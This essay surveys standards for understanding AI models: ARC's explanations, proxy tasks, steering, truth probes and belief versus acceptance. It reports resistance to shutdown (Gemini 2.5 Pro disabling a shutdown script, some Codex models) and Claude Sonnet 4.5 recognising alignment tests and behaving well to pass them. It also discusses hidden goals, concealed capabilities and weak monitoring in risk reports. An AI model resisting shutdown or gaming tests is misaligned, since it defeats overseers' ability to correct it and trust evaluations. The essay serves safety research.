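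There is a good case for calling this understanding, even though the observer is a program. ARC's algorithm would do more than an exact copy of the model, which shows only what happens on the inputs we try. The algorithm would have to derive its answer from the model's structure, and the same explanation would have to work for many questions nobody had chosen in advance. We ask for something similar when we test whether a student understands a method or has memorised the examples.

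In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) connects the idea to how mathematicians and physicists work. When a simulation of billiard balls gives an unexpected result, people can nearly always explain it eventually, with calculations that agree with the simulation. Anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem, but nobody can derive that rate from its weights. Christiano, who leads ARC, thinks an explanation very probably exists, but he puts the chance that finding one will be practical at under 50 per cent. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete.

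One argument against counting an unreadable explanation as understanding is that understanding normally involves someone grasping how things fit together. Such an explanation would also be useless to a customer who wants to know why a lender turned her down. An explanation as long as the network compresses nothing, so it fails the test that Ayonrinde and Jaburi base on the link between understanding and compression. Surprise accounting can count a lookup table as a full explanation of a network that has memorised unrelated facts, provided no shorter explanation would do. That may be right for such a network, but it fits oddly with Block's argument that a table of replies has no intelligence.

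ARC's networks show that a good estimate and human understanding don't always occur together. People can describe what several units in the 432-parameter network do, but they can't efficiently derive the network's accuracy. They can calculate the average output of wide random networks very accurately, though these networks contain no learned method to understand. They have both a good estimate and understanding only for the 10-parameter network and perhaps the 32-parameter one. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but "perhaps not" interpretability. The published summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, instead suggests that the matching sampling principle could give mechanistic interpretability a formal definition.

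Someone who only wants to know how likely a catastrophe is may care less about whether the explanation is readable than whether the number is right. People already accept some mathematical proofs that are too long for anyone to read, because a computer has checked every step. ARC's explanations might not come with such a check, because the estimator doesn't have to verify that an explanation is true, and ARC argues that it sometimes couldn't. For instance, if training selected an unusually unlucky network, the algorithm that monitored training could report this but might have no short way to prove it. Estimates would instead be guaranteed to be accurate on average over the random choices made in training, so anyone relying on an estimate for one particular model would have to trust the process that produced its explanation.

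## How the standards perform on practical tasks

ARC is still working on networks with a few hundred parameters, while developers have to make decisions about commercial models now. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the insides of models, stopped aiming for near-complete reverse-engineering. Reverse-engineering a network would mean using its weights to work out the procedure it follows. The team now picks problems it thinks matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) and uses whatever method solves them, even if that doesn't involve looking inside the model.

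### Judging research by proxy tasks

A proxy task is an objective task that gives researchers feedback on their progress towards a goal they can't yet test directly. Suppose the goal is to catch a future model that hides what it is trying to do. Researchers can't experiment on future models, but they can train a current one to pursue a hidden goal and test whether people who don't know the goal can find it. Marks and colleagues did this. A simpler proxy task is to use a hypothesis to predict the effect of an intervention and then try the intervention. The DeepMind team considers a proxy task good if success on it would convince researchers that they had moved closer to the goal.

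The team thinks its own work on sparse autoencoders lacked such a task. These tools split a layer's activations into many candidate features, only a few of which are active at once, and then rebuild the activations from the features. For much of 2024, the team judged the autoencoders by how few features they used and how accurately they rebuilt the activations.

One measure of accuracy is how much of the model's performance remains when the autoencoder's rebuilt activations replace the real ones. Suppose the model's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 when researchers set the layer's activations to zero, and is 2.4 with the rebuilt activations. The autoencoder has then recovered 7.6 of the 8.0 points, or 95 per cent. Researchers didn't know how to interpret such a score, because the missing 5 per cent could be noise or could contain the features an auditor needs. Larger autoencoders pick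 up concepts that smaller ones leave out, so at least some of what is missing isn't noise.

The team says it learned far more by trying autoencoders on specific tasks. It had predicted that a probe built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly wrong. Autoencoders also worked poorly for removing knowledge from models. They were more useful for discovery, when researchers didn't know in advance what to look for. For example, they revealed that models represent whether they can recall facts about a particular person or thing. The team gave autoencoders a lower priority but didn't conclude that they were useless.

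Simpler methods sometimes work better than the team's specialism. In one of the team's investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a series of maths problems on a computer and learned that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation.

The researchers started by reading Gemini's chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused. It couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes prioritized the problems. To test this explanation, they added an instruction that shutdown took absolute precedence, and Gemini then always complied. They didn't need to examine the model's activations. The explanation may not hold for other models, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted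 shutdown even with the added instruction.

### Suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests

The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising that it was being tested, and it chose the most ethical action to pass.

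Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to suppress this awareness with a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents a concept as a direction in the model's activations. Researchers can make one by averaging the activations on texts that involve the concept, then subtracting the averages for similar texts that don't. If an activation averages 0.8 in texts about being tested and 0.3 in the rest, its entry in the vector is 0.5. Adding the vector to the activations while the model runs strengthens the concept, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. When Lindsey's team subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in about 8 per cent of cases.

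The result gave Anthropic a strong reason not to use the 0 per cent figure as a forecast. Running more of the same tests would not have exposed the problem, because a model that recognises the tests could pass every one.

The 8 per cent figure isn't a forecast of real use either. The DeepMind team considers today's alignment tests highly contrived, the steering removed only some of the model's awareness, and the public uses the model without steering. A forecast would have to be checked against the model's behaviour after release, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did with their simulations at OpenAI.

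The experiment partly met the causal standard. Changing the activations changed the behaviour, which is evidence that something in the vector affects how the model acts. But the experiment didn't identify the steps between suspecting a test and behaving well, so it provided no proposed algorithm to check by swapping activations.

Researchers also can't be sure what the vector represents. It might include concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could produce bad conduct that the model would never otherwise show. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened but considers it important to check. The vector might also represent awareness that a scenario is fictional, which differs slightly from awareness of a test. Researchers can subtract unrelated vectors of the same size to see whether any disturbance would have the same effect, but that comparison can't separate two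 concepts that share one vector.

Developers learned from the experiment, before release, that a perfect test result was unreliable. The experiment didn't test whether the model's answers agreed with one another, establish why it gave any particular answer or derive the 8 per cent from the model's weights. The DeepMind team describes the work as using a model's internals for control, not as interpretability. Autoencoders did no better than the steering vector at this task, although researchers had worked on them for years in the hope of getting cleaner representations of concepts.

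### Whether tasks can guide deep research

People may improve their score on a measure without getting closer to what it was supposed to measure. The DeepMind team describes a lie detector that responds only when a model openly writes that it should lie. The detector could score perfectly on a set of such cases and still miss every lie that a model tells without writing this first. Marks and colleagues' hidden-goal task had a similar weakness. The investigators could search the training data, and a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some successful solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

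The team responds by treating a proxy task as a temporary test. Researchers should keep asking how someone could succeed at the task without making progress on the real goal, and change the task when they find a way. This should catch many failures, but only those that somebody thinks of. A developer who has never seen a careful liar may not realise that the lie detector's test set contains only careless ones. Tasks that require a prediction about a new intervention are harder to pass with a shortcut, and they help test whether the researchers understand anything.

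Other critics think the approach will discourage the most important research. One responded to the team's announcement by arguing that major scientific insights usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that it is nearly impossible to predict how they will be useful. Newton and Darwin, the critic said, could not have predicted how understanding mechanics or evolution would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The same critic thought that much of the AI safety field had stopped trying to understand intelligence and had settled for small improvements. Another participant replied that small improvements account for the vast majority of progress.

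The DeepMind team concedes that the point about curiosity may be right, and its members disagree about how much undirected research to do. The team wants some of the field to continue with it, but thinks researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it, though the team admits this is hard to measure. Its compromise is for researchers to explore freely for a limited period, often two weeks, and then look for a task on which the findings are useful. They may choose the task after making the discovery, and if they can't find one, they may extend the period once.

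The success in the Sonnet 4.5 case is good evidence for testing an insight on a practical problem, but weaker evidence for letting the test direct the research from the start. Lindsey uses objective tasks to check results at the end but doesn't find them particularly helpful during research. His team usually picks an interesting question or behaviour and experiments until they work out what is going on.

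### The dispute over legible neurons

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire proposed as a working hypothesis that the insides of networks are much easier to read than most researchers believe. The essay is about neurons, the individual units of a network, many of which had seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

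The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers would then have to separate the concepts before they could study the network, and sparse autoencoders are meant to do this. Cammarata, who helped find the early evidence for superposition at OpenAI, now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. The neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

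Cammarata proposes that most neurons that respond to apparently unrelated things started by responding to one thing and expanded from there. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". The combination might seem arbitrary in the finished neuron, but someone who had watched it develop during training could explain it.

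The essay compares two versions of the image network InceptionV1 with the same size and training data. Cammarata and colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original. After changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easily interpretable. This suggests that the original layer was hard to interpret largely because of the network's design, not because the network had too few neurons.

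The main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative directions in which it can be active. Roughly 90 per cent of the poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent had no explanation yet. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

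Cammarata warns against relying too much on the exact numbers, because they depend on what counts as one job and on how weak a response researchers include. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. One tool reported that this neuron also had unrelated jobs, but often the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

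These judgements can be generous, since people can usually find something that two examples have in common. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, objected that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). One way to test a description is to try it on new cases. If the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape, it should also respond to that shape in pictures with no cats or cars.

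Even accurate descriptions of individual neurons may not explain complex behaviour, which depends on the way many neurons interact. ARC's researchers ran into this difficulty with their 432-parameter network. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata also considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

A small share of unexplained neurons can matter too. If researchers understand 97 per cent of poles, and a behaviour depends on 100 poles chosen at random, the chance that they understand all 100 is about 5 per cent. They might not need to understand them all if a few poles account for most of the behaviour. The DeepMind team generally thinks that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance.

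Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote in response to the essay that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. This doesn't directly contradict the 90 per cent figure, because Cammarata is counting neurons whose function someone can name, while ARC's standard requires an explanation from which someone can calculate what the whole network does. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems easier. Nanda found the work interesting but thought it didn't significantly change the prospects for interpretability.

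If Cammarata is right, researchers can study a network's own neurons without first training an autoencoder, which would save much work. Proxy tasks could help show how useful this approach is. For example, three groups could look for a model's hidden goal, one using descriptions of its neurons, another using an autoencoder, and the third only by talking to the model.

### What a real safety judgement relied on

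Developers already have to judge whether their models are safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents such a judgement as an argument. It claims, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they conceal, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

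Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with four arguments, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. It rates the conclusion of each argument as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" but their combined conclusion as "very unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. But if models can recognise tests and behave well in them, both the alignment assessment and the experience with earlier models could be misleading. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

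METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. They agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples in that version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

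Evidence about capabilities can support a judgement like this without any knowledge of a model's goals. A misaligned model causes a catastrophe only if it is able to, it tries to and the safeguards fail. If evaluators can show that the chance that it is able to is at most 1 per cent, the chance of a catastrophe is also at most 1 per cent, whatever the odds of the other two conditions. This evidence is behavioural, because it comes from watching what models can and can't do. It depends on models performing as well as they can in tests, so Anthropic has to argue that they aren't hiding strong capabilities.

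The argument from limited capabilities also weakens as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning that AI was automating research. Once evaluators can no longer say that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, they need evidence about how it will behave and whether the safeguards will hold.

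METR (2026) had already found weaknesses in that evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. Its main disagreement was about how reliably the alignment assessment would detect problems. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. Steering against evaluation awareness is one way to make such an assessment more sensitive, and it doesn't require a complete account of the model. But evaluators would need to know how much awareness remained before relying on a low rate of misbehaviour under steering.

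### Matching the standard to the purpose

Each standard requires different access to the model and can be met through different shortcuts. A proxy task can use any of the standards, so the table lists it as a test of research methods.

| Standard or test | Access needed | What it can establish | How someone can pass without understanding | Suitable purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural predictability | Inputs and outputs, ideally including real use | How often a model succeeds or misbehaves on inputs like those in the tests | Run a copy of the model | Deciding whether to rely on a model or release it |
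| Internal consistency | Answers to related questions | That some answers must be wrong, or that one short description fits them all | Find that a model always says 50 per cent or always picks the first option, which satisfies some checks | Checking answers that nobody can grade |
| Faithful explanation of one output | The explanation and the model's answers to changed inputs | Which details affected the answer, and whether the explanation helps predict similar cases | Solve the task independently and assume the model will agree | Contesting a decision or investigating an error |
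| Causal account of a mechanism | Weights and activations that researchers can change | How particular internal parts affect a behaviour under the interventions tried | Use a mapping so flexible that it does the algorithm's work | Repairing or controlling a behaviour |
| Estimate or proof derived from the weights | Weights, and possibly a record of training | An error rate or the chance of a rare output, with a guarantee if there is a proof | Check every possible input by brute force | Assessing rare failures, so far only in small or random networks |
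| Proxy task | Whatever the task requires | That a method or insight works on that task | Exploit a quirk of the task | Choosing between research methods |

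## The search for beliefs, desires and intentions inside a model

The standards described so far don't require an observer to know what a model believes or wants, but a rival project makes that knowledge its goal. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes explaining AI systems by their attitudes to propositions. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it is hot outside". Someone can believe this, want it, fear it or suppose it for the sake of argument, and each attitude leads to different behaviour.

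Chalmers argues that safety researchers need to know a model's beliefs, desires and intentions. If they find that features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even knowing the whole proposition isn't enough, because a model that represents that lenders often refuse loans to some group might be describing the world or might have those refusals as a goal.

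The project's long-term aim is a thought log, a running list of a system's most relevant attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. Chalmers accepts that a description of the algorithm will often predict behaviour better than a log. But a log would contain reasons that people can follow, and it could express patterns that are absent from a description of the algorithm.

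Theories of what mental states represent mostly rely on two kinds of evidence, which Chalmers calls information and use. Research on the board game Othello provides both. Researchers trained a network on game moves, then trained probes to predict from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. The probes' success showed that the activations carried information about the board. When the researchers altered the activations so that a black piece would register as white, the network produced moves that fit the altered board, which suggests that it used the information.

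### What a belief would have to do

According to Friedman and Duede, researchers usually look for a mental state in a model by listing what such a state must do, finding a candidate inside the network and checking it against the list. The method suits representationalism, the view that having a belief or desire requires an internal state with the right content and causal role.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for counting an internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to varying degrees. The leading candidate for such a state is a direction in activation space. The activations at one point in a network are a list of thousands of numbers, and a direction is a way of weighting those numbers to get a single score. A truth direction would score true statements higher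 than false ones.

An accurate direction must separate true from false statements on subjects the model ought to know about, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Researchers can test this only on settled facts, such as the locations of cities. This excludes claims about free will or the benefits of multivitamins, the kind of question on which they might most like to know a model's opinion.

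Coherence requires related statements to get suitably related scores. If "Paris is in France" scores high, "Paris is not in France" should score low, and a reworded statement should get the same score as the original. The direction should also work for statements joined by "and". Uniformity requires the same direction to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein include it because researchers want to read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answer and so can't train a new probe.

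Last, the model must use the direction to produce its output. If researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end, and the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain instead of an umbrella, that is evidence of use. But it is generally hard to say what effect a belief should have without knowing the model's aims. True beliefs would help both a model that aims to inform people and one that aims to deceive them, but the two would write different things.

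### How a truth probe works

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give a typical recipe. They started with 1,594 statements about the locations of cities, half of them true. They ran each one through a model and recorded the activations *h* at the final full stop, in one layer. The probe subtracts the average activations *μ*, applies a list of weights *w* and converts the result into a probability that the statement is true:

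*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*w*·(*h* − *μ*)</sup>).

A weighted sum of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and a sum of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts *w* to fit the labels on 70 per cent of the statements, and the researchers test the probe on the rest. The probe never receives the text of the statements. The trained weights are the candidate truth direction.

Researchers usually report the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. This measure, the AUROC, is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for one that guesses at random. An AUROC of 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

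### Early failures and the problem of "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and the probes were highly accurate on their test statements. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of these statements were negated. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original data, but it failed the test of coherence because the correlation did not reliably extend to negated statements.

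Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then reported directions that carried over from one kind of statement to another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecks their results against a baseline that uses only the wording of the statements. The probes Marks and Tegmark trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish translations had an accuracy of 0.97 in models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. The baseline's accuracy was 0.49, so the probes must have relied on more than wording.

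Other transfers were much worse. Probes trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements scored 0.07 in the smaller model and 0.55 in the larger one. The baseline scored 0, presumably because wording that signals truth in one set signals falsehood in the other. The direction found in the smaller model was wrong about nearly all the "smaller than" statements, so it can hardly represent truth in general.

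Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation in 2024. They proposed that the activations for a statement are roughly

*a* = *μ* + *τt*<sub>G</sub> + *τpt*<sub>P</sub>,

where *μ* is the average for the topic, *τ* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction *t*<sub>G</sub> marks truth in both kinds of statement. The direction *t*<sub>P</sub> marks truth in affirmative statements but is reversed in negated ones.

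A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't separate the two directions, so it mixes them. Suppose a simple probe weights each direction by its size. The table shows its scores in one layer where *t*<sub>P</sub> is twice as large as *t*<sub>G</sub>, and in another where *t*<sub>G</sub> is twice as large.

| Statement | True? | Score when *t*<sub>P</sub> is larger | Score when *t*<sub>G</sub> is larger |
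|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | 1×1 + 2×2 = 5 | 2×2 + 1×1 = 5 |
| Paris is in Japan | no | −1 − 4 = −5 | −4 − 1 = −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | 1 − 4 = −3 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Paris is not in France | no | −1 + 4 = 3 | −4 + 1 = −3 |

The probe classifies affirmative statements perfectly in both layers, but in the earlier layer it gets every negated statement backwards. Poulis and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, *t*<sub>P</sub> explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and *t*<sub>G</sub> about 10 per cent. By the middle layers, *t*<sub>G</sub> explained more of this variation than *t*<sub>P</sub>, and the same kind of probe handled negation well.

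### The evidence in 2026

For simple facts, accuracy and coherence are no longer the main difficulty. *Social Priors* (2026) applies Bürger and colleagues' method to Qwen3-32B and finds a general direction that perfectly separates true from false statements, both affirmative and negated. Across 15 models, the same direction had a median AUROC of 0.96 on 200 new statements. But at a threshold that accepted only 1 per cent of false statements, it typically recognised just half of the true ones, which makes it less reliable for someone who needs to avoid errors.

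Probes do worse on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these had an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the longer lists. Probes also did badly on sums with several steps. The models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't check whether the models could judge the statements correctly when asked. If a model can't work out whether a sum is right, it may have no belief about the answer for a probe to find.

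The evidence on uniformity is mixed. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) finds that directions for different tasks are nearly at right angles, and gives this as the reason probes fail to transfer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) finds that in Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including facts about fiction and ethical judgements, worked well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55, close to guessing, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

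When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their data together, it worked throughout, including on these sycophantic answers. They conclude that general and specialised truth directions exist side by side, and that a probe trained on one subject learns a mixture of them. A probe's failure to transfer to other subjects therefore doesn't show that there is no general direction. Right angles between probes are also weak evidence of that, because the ordinary measure of angle explained only 56 per cent of the variation in how well the probes transferred. A measure that gave more weight to directions in which the activations vary explained 98 per cent.

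A single, general belief signal still does worst on the condition of use. Ying and colleagues found that pushing activations along a specialised direction made the model more confident in correct answers, but pushing them along the general direction, which best meets the condition of uniformity, made it perform slightly worse.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) provides some evidence on the other side. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues moved the representation of a premise along a truth direction to see whether a related conclusion would move too. Their results suggest that such directions causally affect how models draw inferences from a text. They also found that context irrelevant to a statement's truth often changed the probes' output.

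### Candidate desires and intentions

Researchers have done much less work of this kind on desires. On Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's criteria, as Friedman and Duede present them, a desire must have content that can be satisfied or not, have causal effects, and largely fit common-sense psychology. In particular, a system that desires something should tend to act in ways that would bring it about if the system's beliefs were true. Cappelen and Dever use a longer list from Schroeder, and a system has to meet only enough of the items to count as having a desire. These include taking pleasure in the prospect of getting the desired thing and paying attention to information relevant to it.

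Truth probes have no obvious counterpart for desires. Researchers can label statements about cities as true or false, but, as Chalmers points out, they have no independent record of a model's goals to train a probe on. Models deliberately trained to pursue a hidden goal might help, because their goals are at least partly known. A probe that worked on them would still need testing on models that acquired their goals in other ways.

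Behaviour that seems to reveal a desire may have another cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, appeared to resist shutdown because its instructions conflicted. Researchers have also fitted utility functions to models' choices, and these functions might describe desires. But a desire should affect effort as well as answers to questions about preferences, and the preferences these functions describe didn't reliably work as incentives.

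The evidence for intentions is more concrete. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Haiku then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". The planned word therefore influenced the words before it.

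Friedman and Duede recount that the philosopher Iwan Williams compared this evidence with a list of what intentions do. An intention should help bring about what is intended, be able to concern the future, allow for more than one way of carrying it out, involve commitment, and fit into wider plans. Williams considered the rhyme features alongside function vectors, which are a model's internal representations of tasks it picks up from a few examples. Adding such a vector can make a model carry out the task without the examples, such as giving the opposite of each word.

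Both candidates met the first three requirements fairly well, though the evidence about the future covers only about ten tokens ahead. Commitment was more doubtful, because alternative rhymes kept influencing the line after the model had apparently settled on one. Williams concluded that if these states are intentions, they differ from human ones. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a Plan B in mind and choose ways of carrying out Plan A that leave it open.

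Researchers could test this by ruling out the planned word halfway through the line. If the model had been keeping an alternative open, the words it had already written should suit that alternative better than chance would predict. Researchers could also add distractions that give no reason to change the plan. A model that switched rhymes anyway would show little of the stability we expect of an intention.

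### Telling belief from its neighbours

A state can pass many of these tests without being a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that in any usable set of test statements, the true ones also tend to be widely believed and easy to verify online. A direction that tracked what most people in the West believe could therefore be accurate and largely coherent. Friedman and Duede add that researchers may find whichever concept they look for. In the Othello research, labelling squares by colour gave very different results from labelling them by whose turn it was.

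Researchers can separate these properties by testing statements for which the properties differ, such as popular myths that a model reliably identifies as false. If the myths scored as high as ordinary truths, the direction would be tracking popular opinion.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used a similar contrast. They had models speak as historical figures such as Charles Darwin and compared two sets of false statements. One set contained claims the person would probably have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and the other contained claims on the same topics that the person would have rejected.

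After training on examples of a character's answers, Llama 3.3 70B played the part convincingly, but its internal representation of the claims the character would have accepted changed little. On a probe's scale, where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, those claims rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. They had therefore scored about 0.38 before the training, well above the average false statement. This would be expected if the probe partly tracks how plausible a statement sounds, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge it may.

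They also had the models assert such claims and then told them that many experts disagreed. The trained model stood by 14 per cent of the claims. More intensive character training raised this to 62 per cent and increased the claims' probe scores by 0.124. In a model with emergent misalignment, the probe scores of false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended 56 per cent of the false claims in a broader test. Probe scores and behaviour therefore ranked the models differently. Backing down doesn't prove disbelief, since the model with the lighter character training defended only 65 per cent of true statements that its characters would have accepted.

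*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) introduced the tests of depth that this work adapts. The researchers tried to make Llama 3.3 70B treat false claims as true, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Then they checked whether the model applied the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it still affirmed the claim when another model argued against it. They compared persuasive prompts with further training on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the claim as true.

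When Slocum and colleagues prompted a model to accept false claims, it used them in its work, and ordinary truth probes classified most of them as true. But the model often abandoned the claims when challenged. After training on the documents, it usually kept them, except for blatant falsehoods such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A truth probe alone would not have revealed this difference. The result for prompts seems to conflict with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that role-play prompts barely change how a model represents truth. Differences in the instructions may explain the conflict, because Slocum and colleagues chose the most convincing of 20 prompts for each claim, while Sturgeon and colleagues asked the model to speak as somebody who had believed the claims.

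Training can also make behavioural tests less informative. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model to treat any statement inside a special tag as true. The original model acted on new false facts without mentioning that they came from the prompt 9 per cent of the time, and this rose to 86 per cent after training on 10,000 other facts. They then rewarded the model for not mentioning the source, which could teach it to omit the source without making it believe the fact.

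A second source of evidence was whether words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared prominently in a readout of the model's internal states. They did when the original model processed a false fact in the tag, but not in the trained models. This counts against the idea that the trained models internally represented the facts as false while acting on them. It doesn't show that the models believed the facts, because a model could act on a claim without representing it as either true or false.

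That possibility is acceptance, which here means treating a claim as good enough to act on. *Goal-oriented Dialog as a Collaborative Subordinated Activity involving Collective Acceptance* (2008) lists some properties that distinguish it from belief, citing a 2001 work by Wray. Acceptance is voluntary, depends on what is useful, and is all or nothing, whereas belief comes in degrees. A lawyer can accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial while privately doubting it.

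Some researchers avoid the distinction. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses Ward and colleagues' definition, under which a system believes a claim if it acts as though it has observed that the claim is true, and would act differently if it observed that the claim was false. Researchers can easily test this by changing what the system observes. But the lawyer would also meet this definition, since a confession from the client might change how the lawyer argued the case.

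Friedman and Duede suggest distinguishing belief from acceptance by varying the evidence and the practical stakes separately, since only acceptance should shift with the stakes. The experiment has to measure confidence as well as action, because a model with a fixed belief may act differently when more is at stake. Suppose a model is 95 per cent confident that a mushroom is edible. If eating it is worth 1 when it is edible and −10 when it isn't, the expected value is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, so the model should recommend eating it. If eating it is worth −100 when it isn't edible, the expected value is 0.95 − 5 = −4.05, so the model should advise against eating it, even though its belief hasn't changed.

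Researchers could therefore vary only how serious a mistake would be, then ask for the model's probability and record its truth score each time. If both stayed the same while the advice changed, that would favour belief. If they changed with the seriousness of a mistake, that would suggest acceptance, but the researchers would first have to check that the new wording hadn't changed the truth score by itself. Poulis and colleagues found that adding the question "Is the following correct?" made the truth direction for simple facts almost perpendicular to the original.

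## Whether looking for a mind is the wrong goal

An experiment that separates belief from acceptance is worth running only if it matters which of the two a model has. Some philosophers think most practical questions about models don't depend on which it is. Others deny that predicting a model and finding a mind in it are separate tasks, because they think having beliefs is just behaving in ways we can predict well by attributing beliefs. Some propose postponing the question, and some argue that models already have beliefs and desires of a modest kind.

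### Studying behaviour first

Friedman and Duede start with what people need to know about models: how to steer them, when to trust and deploy them, how far anyone can predict them and what, if anything, we owe them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Looking inside a model for beliefs and desires is only one way to answer these questions.
2. It can't identify a mental state unless researchers also observe the model in many settings, because different states can look alike in any one of them.
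3. Observing behaviour in many settings can answer many of the questions directly.
4. Researchers should therefore study behaviour first, and they don't need to decide whether models have mental states.

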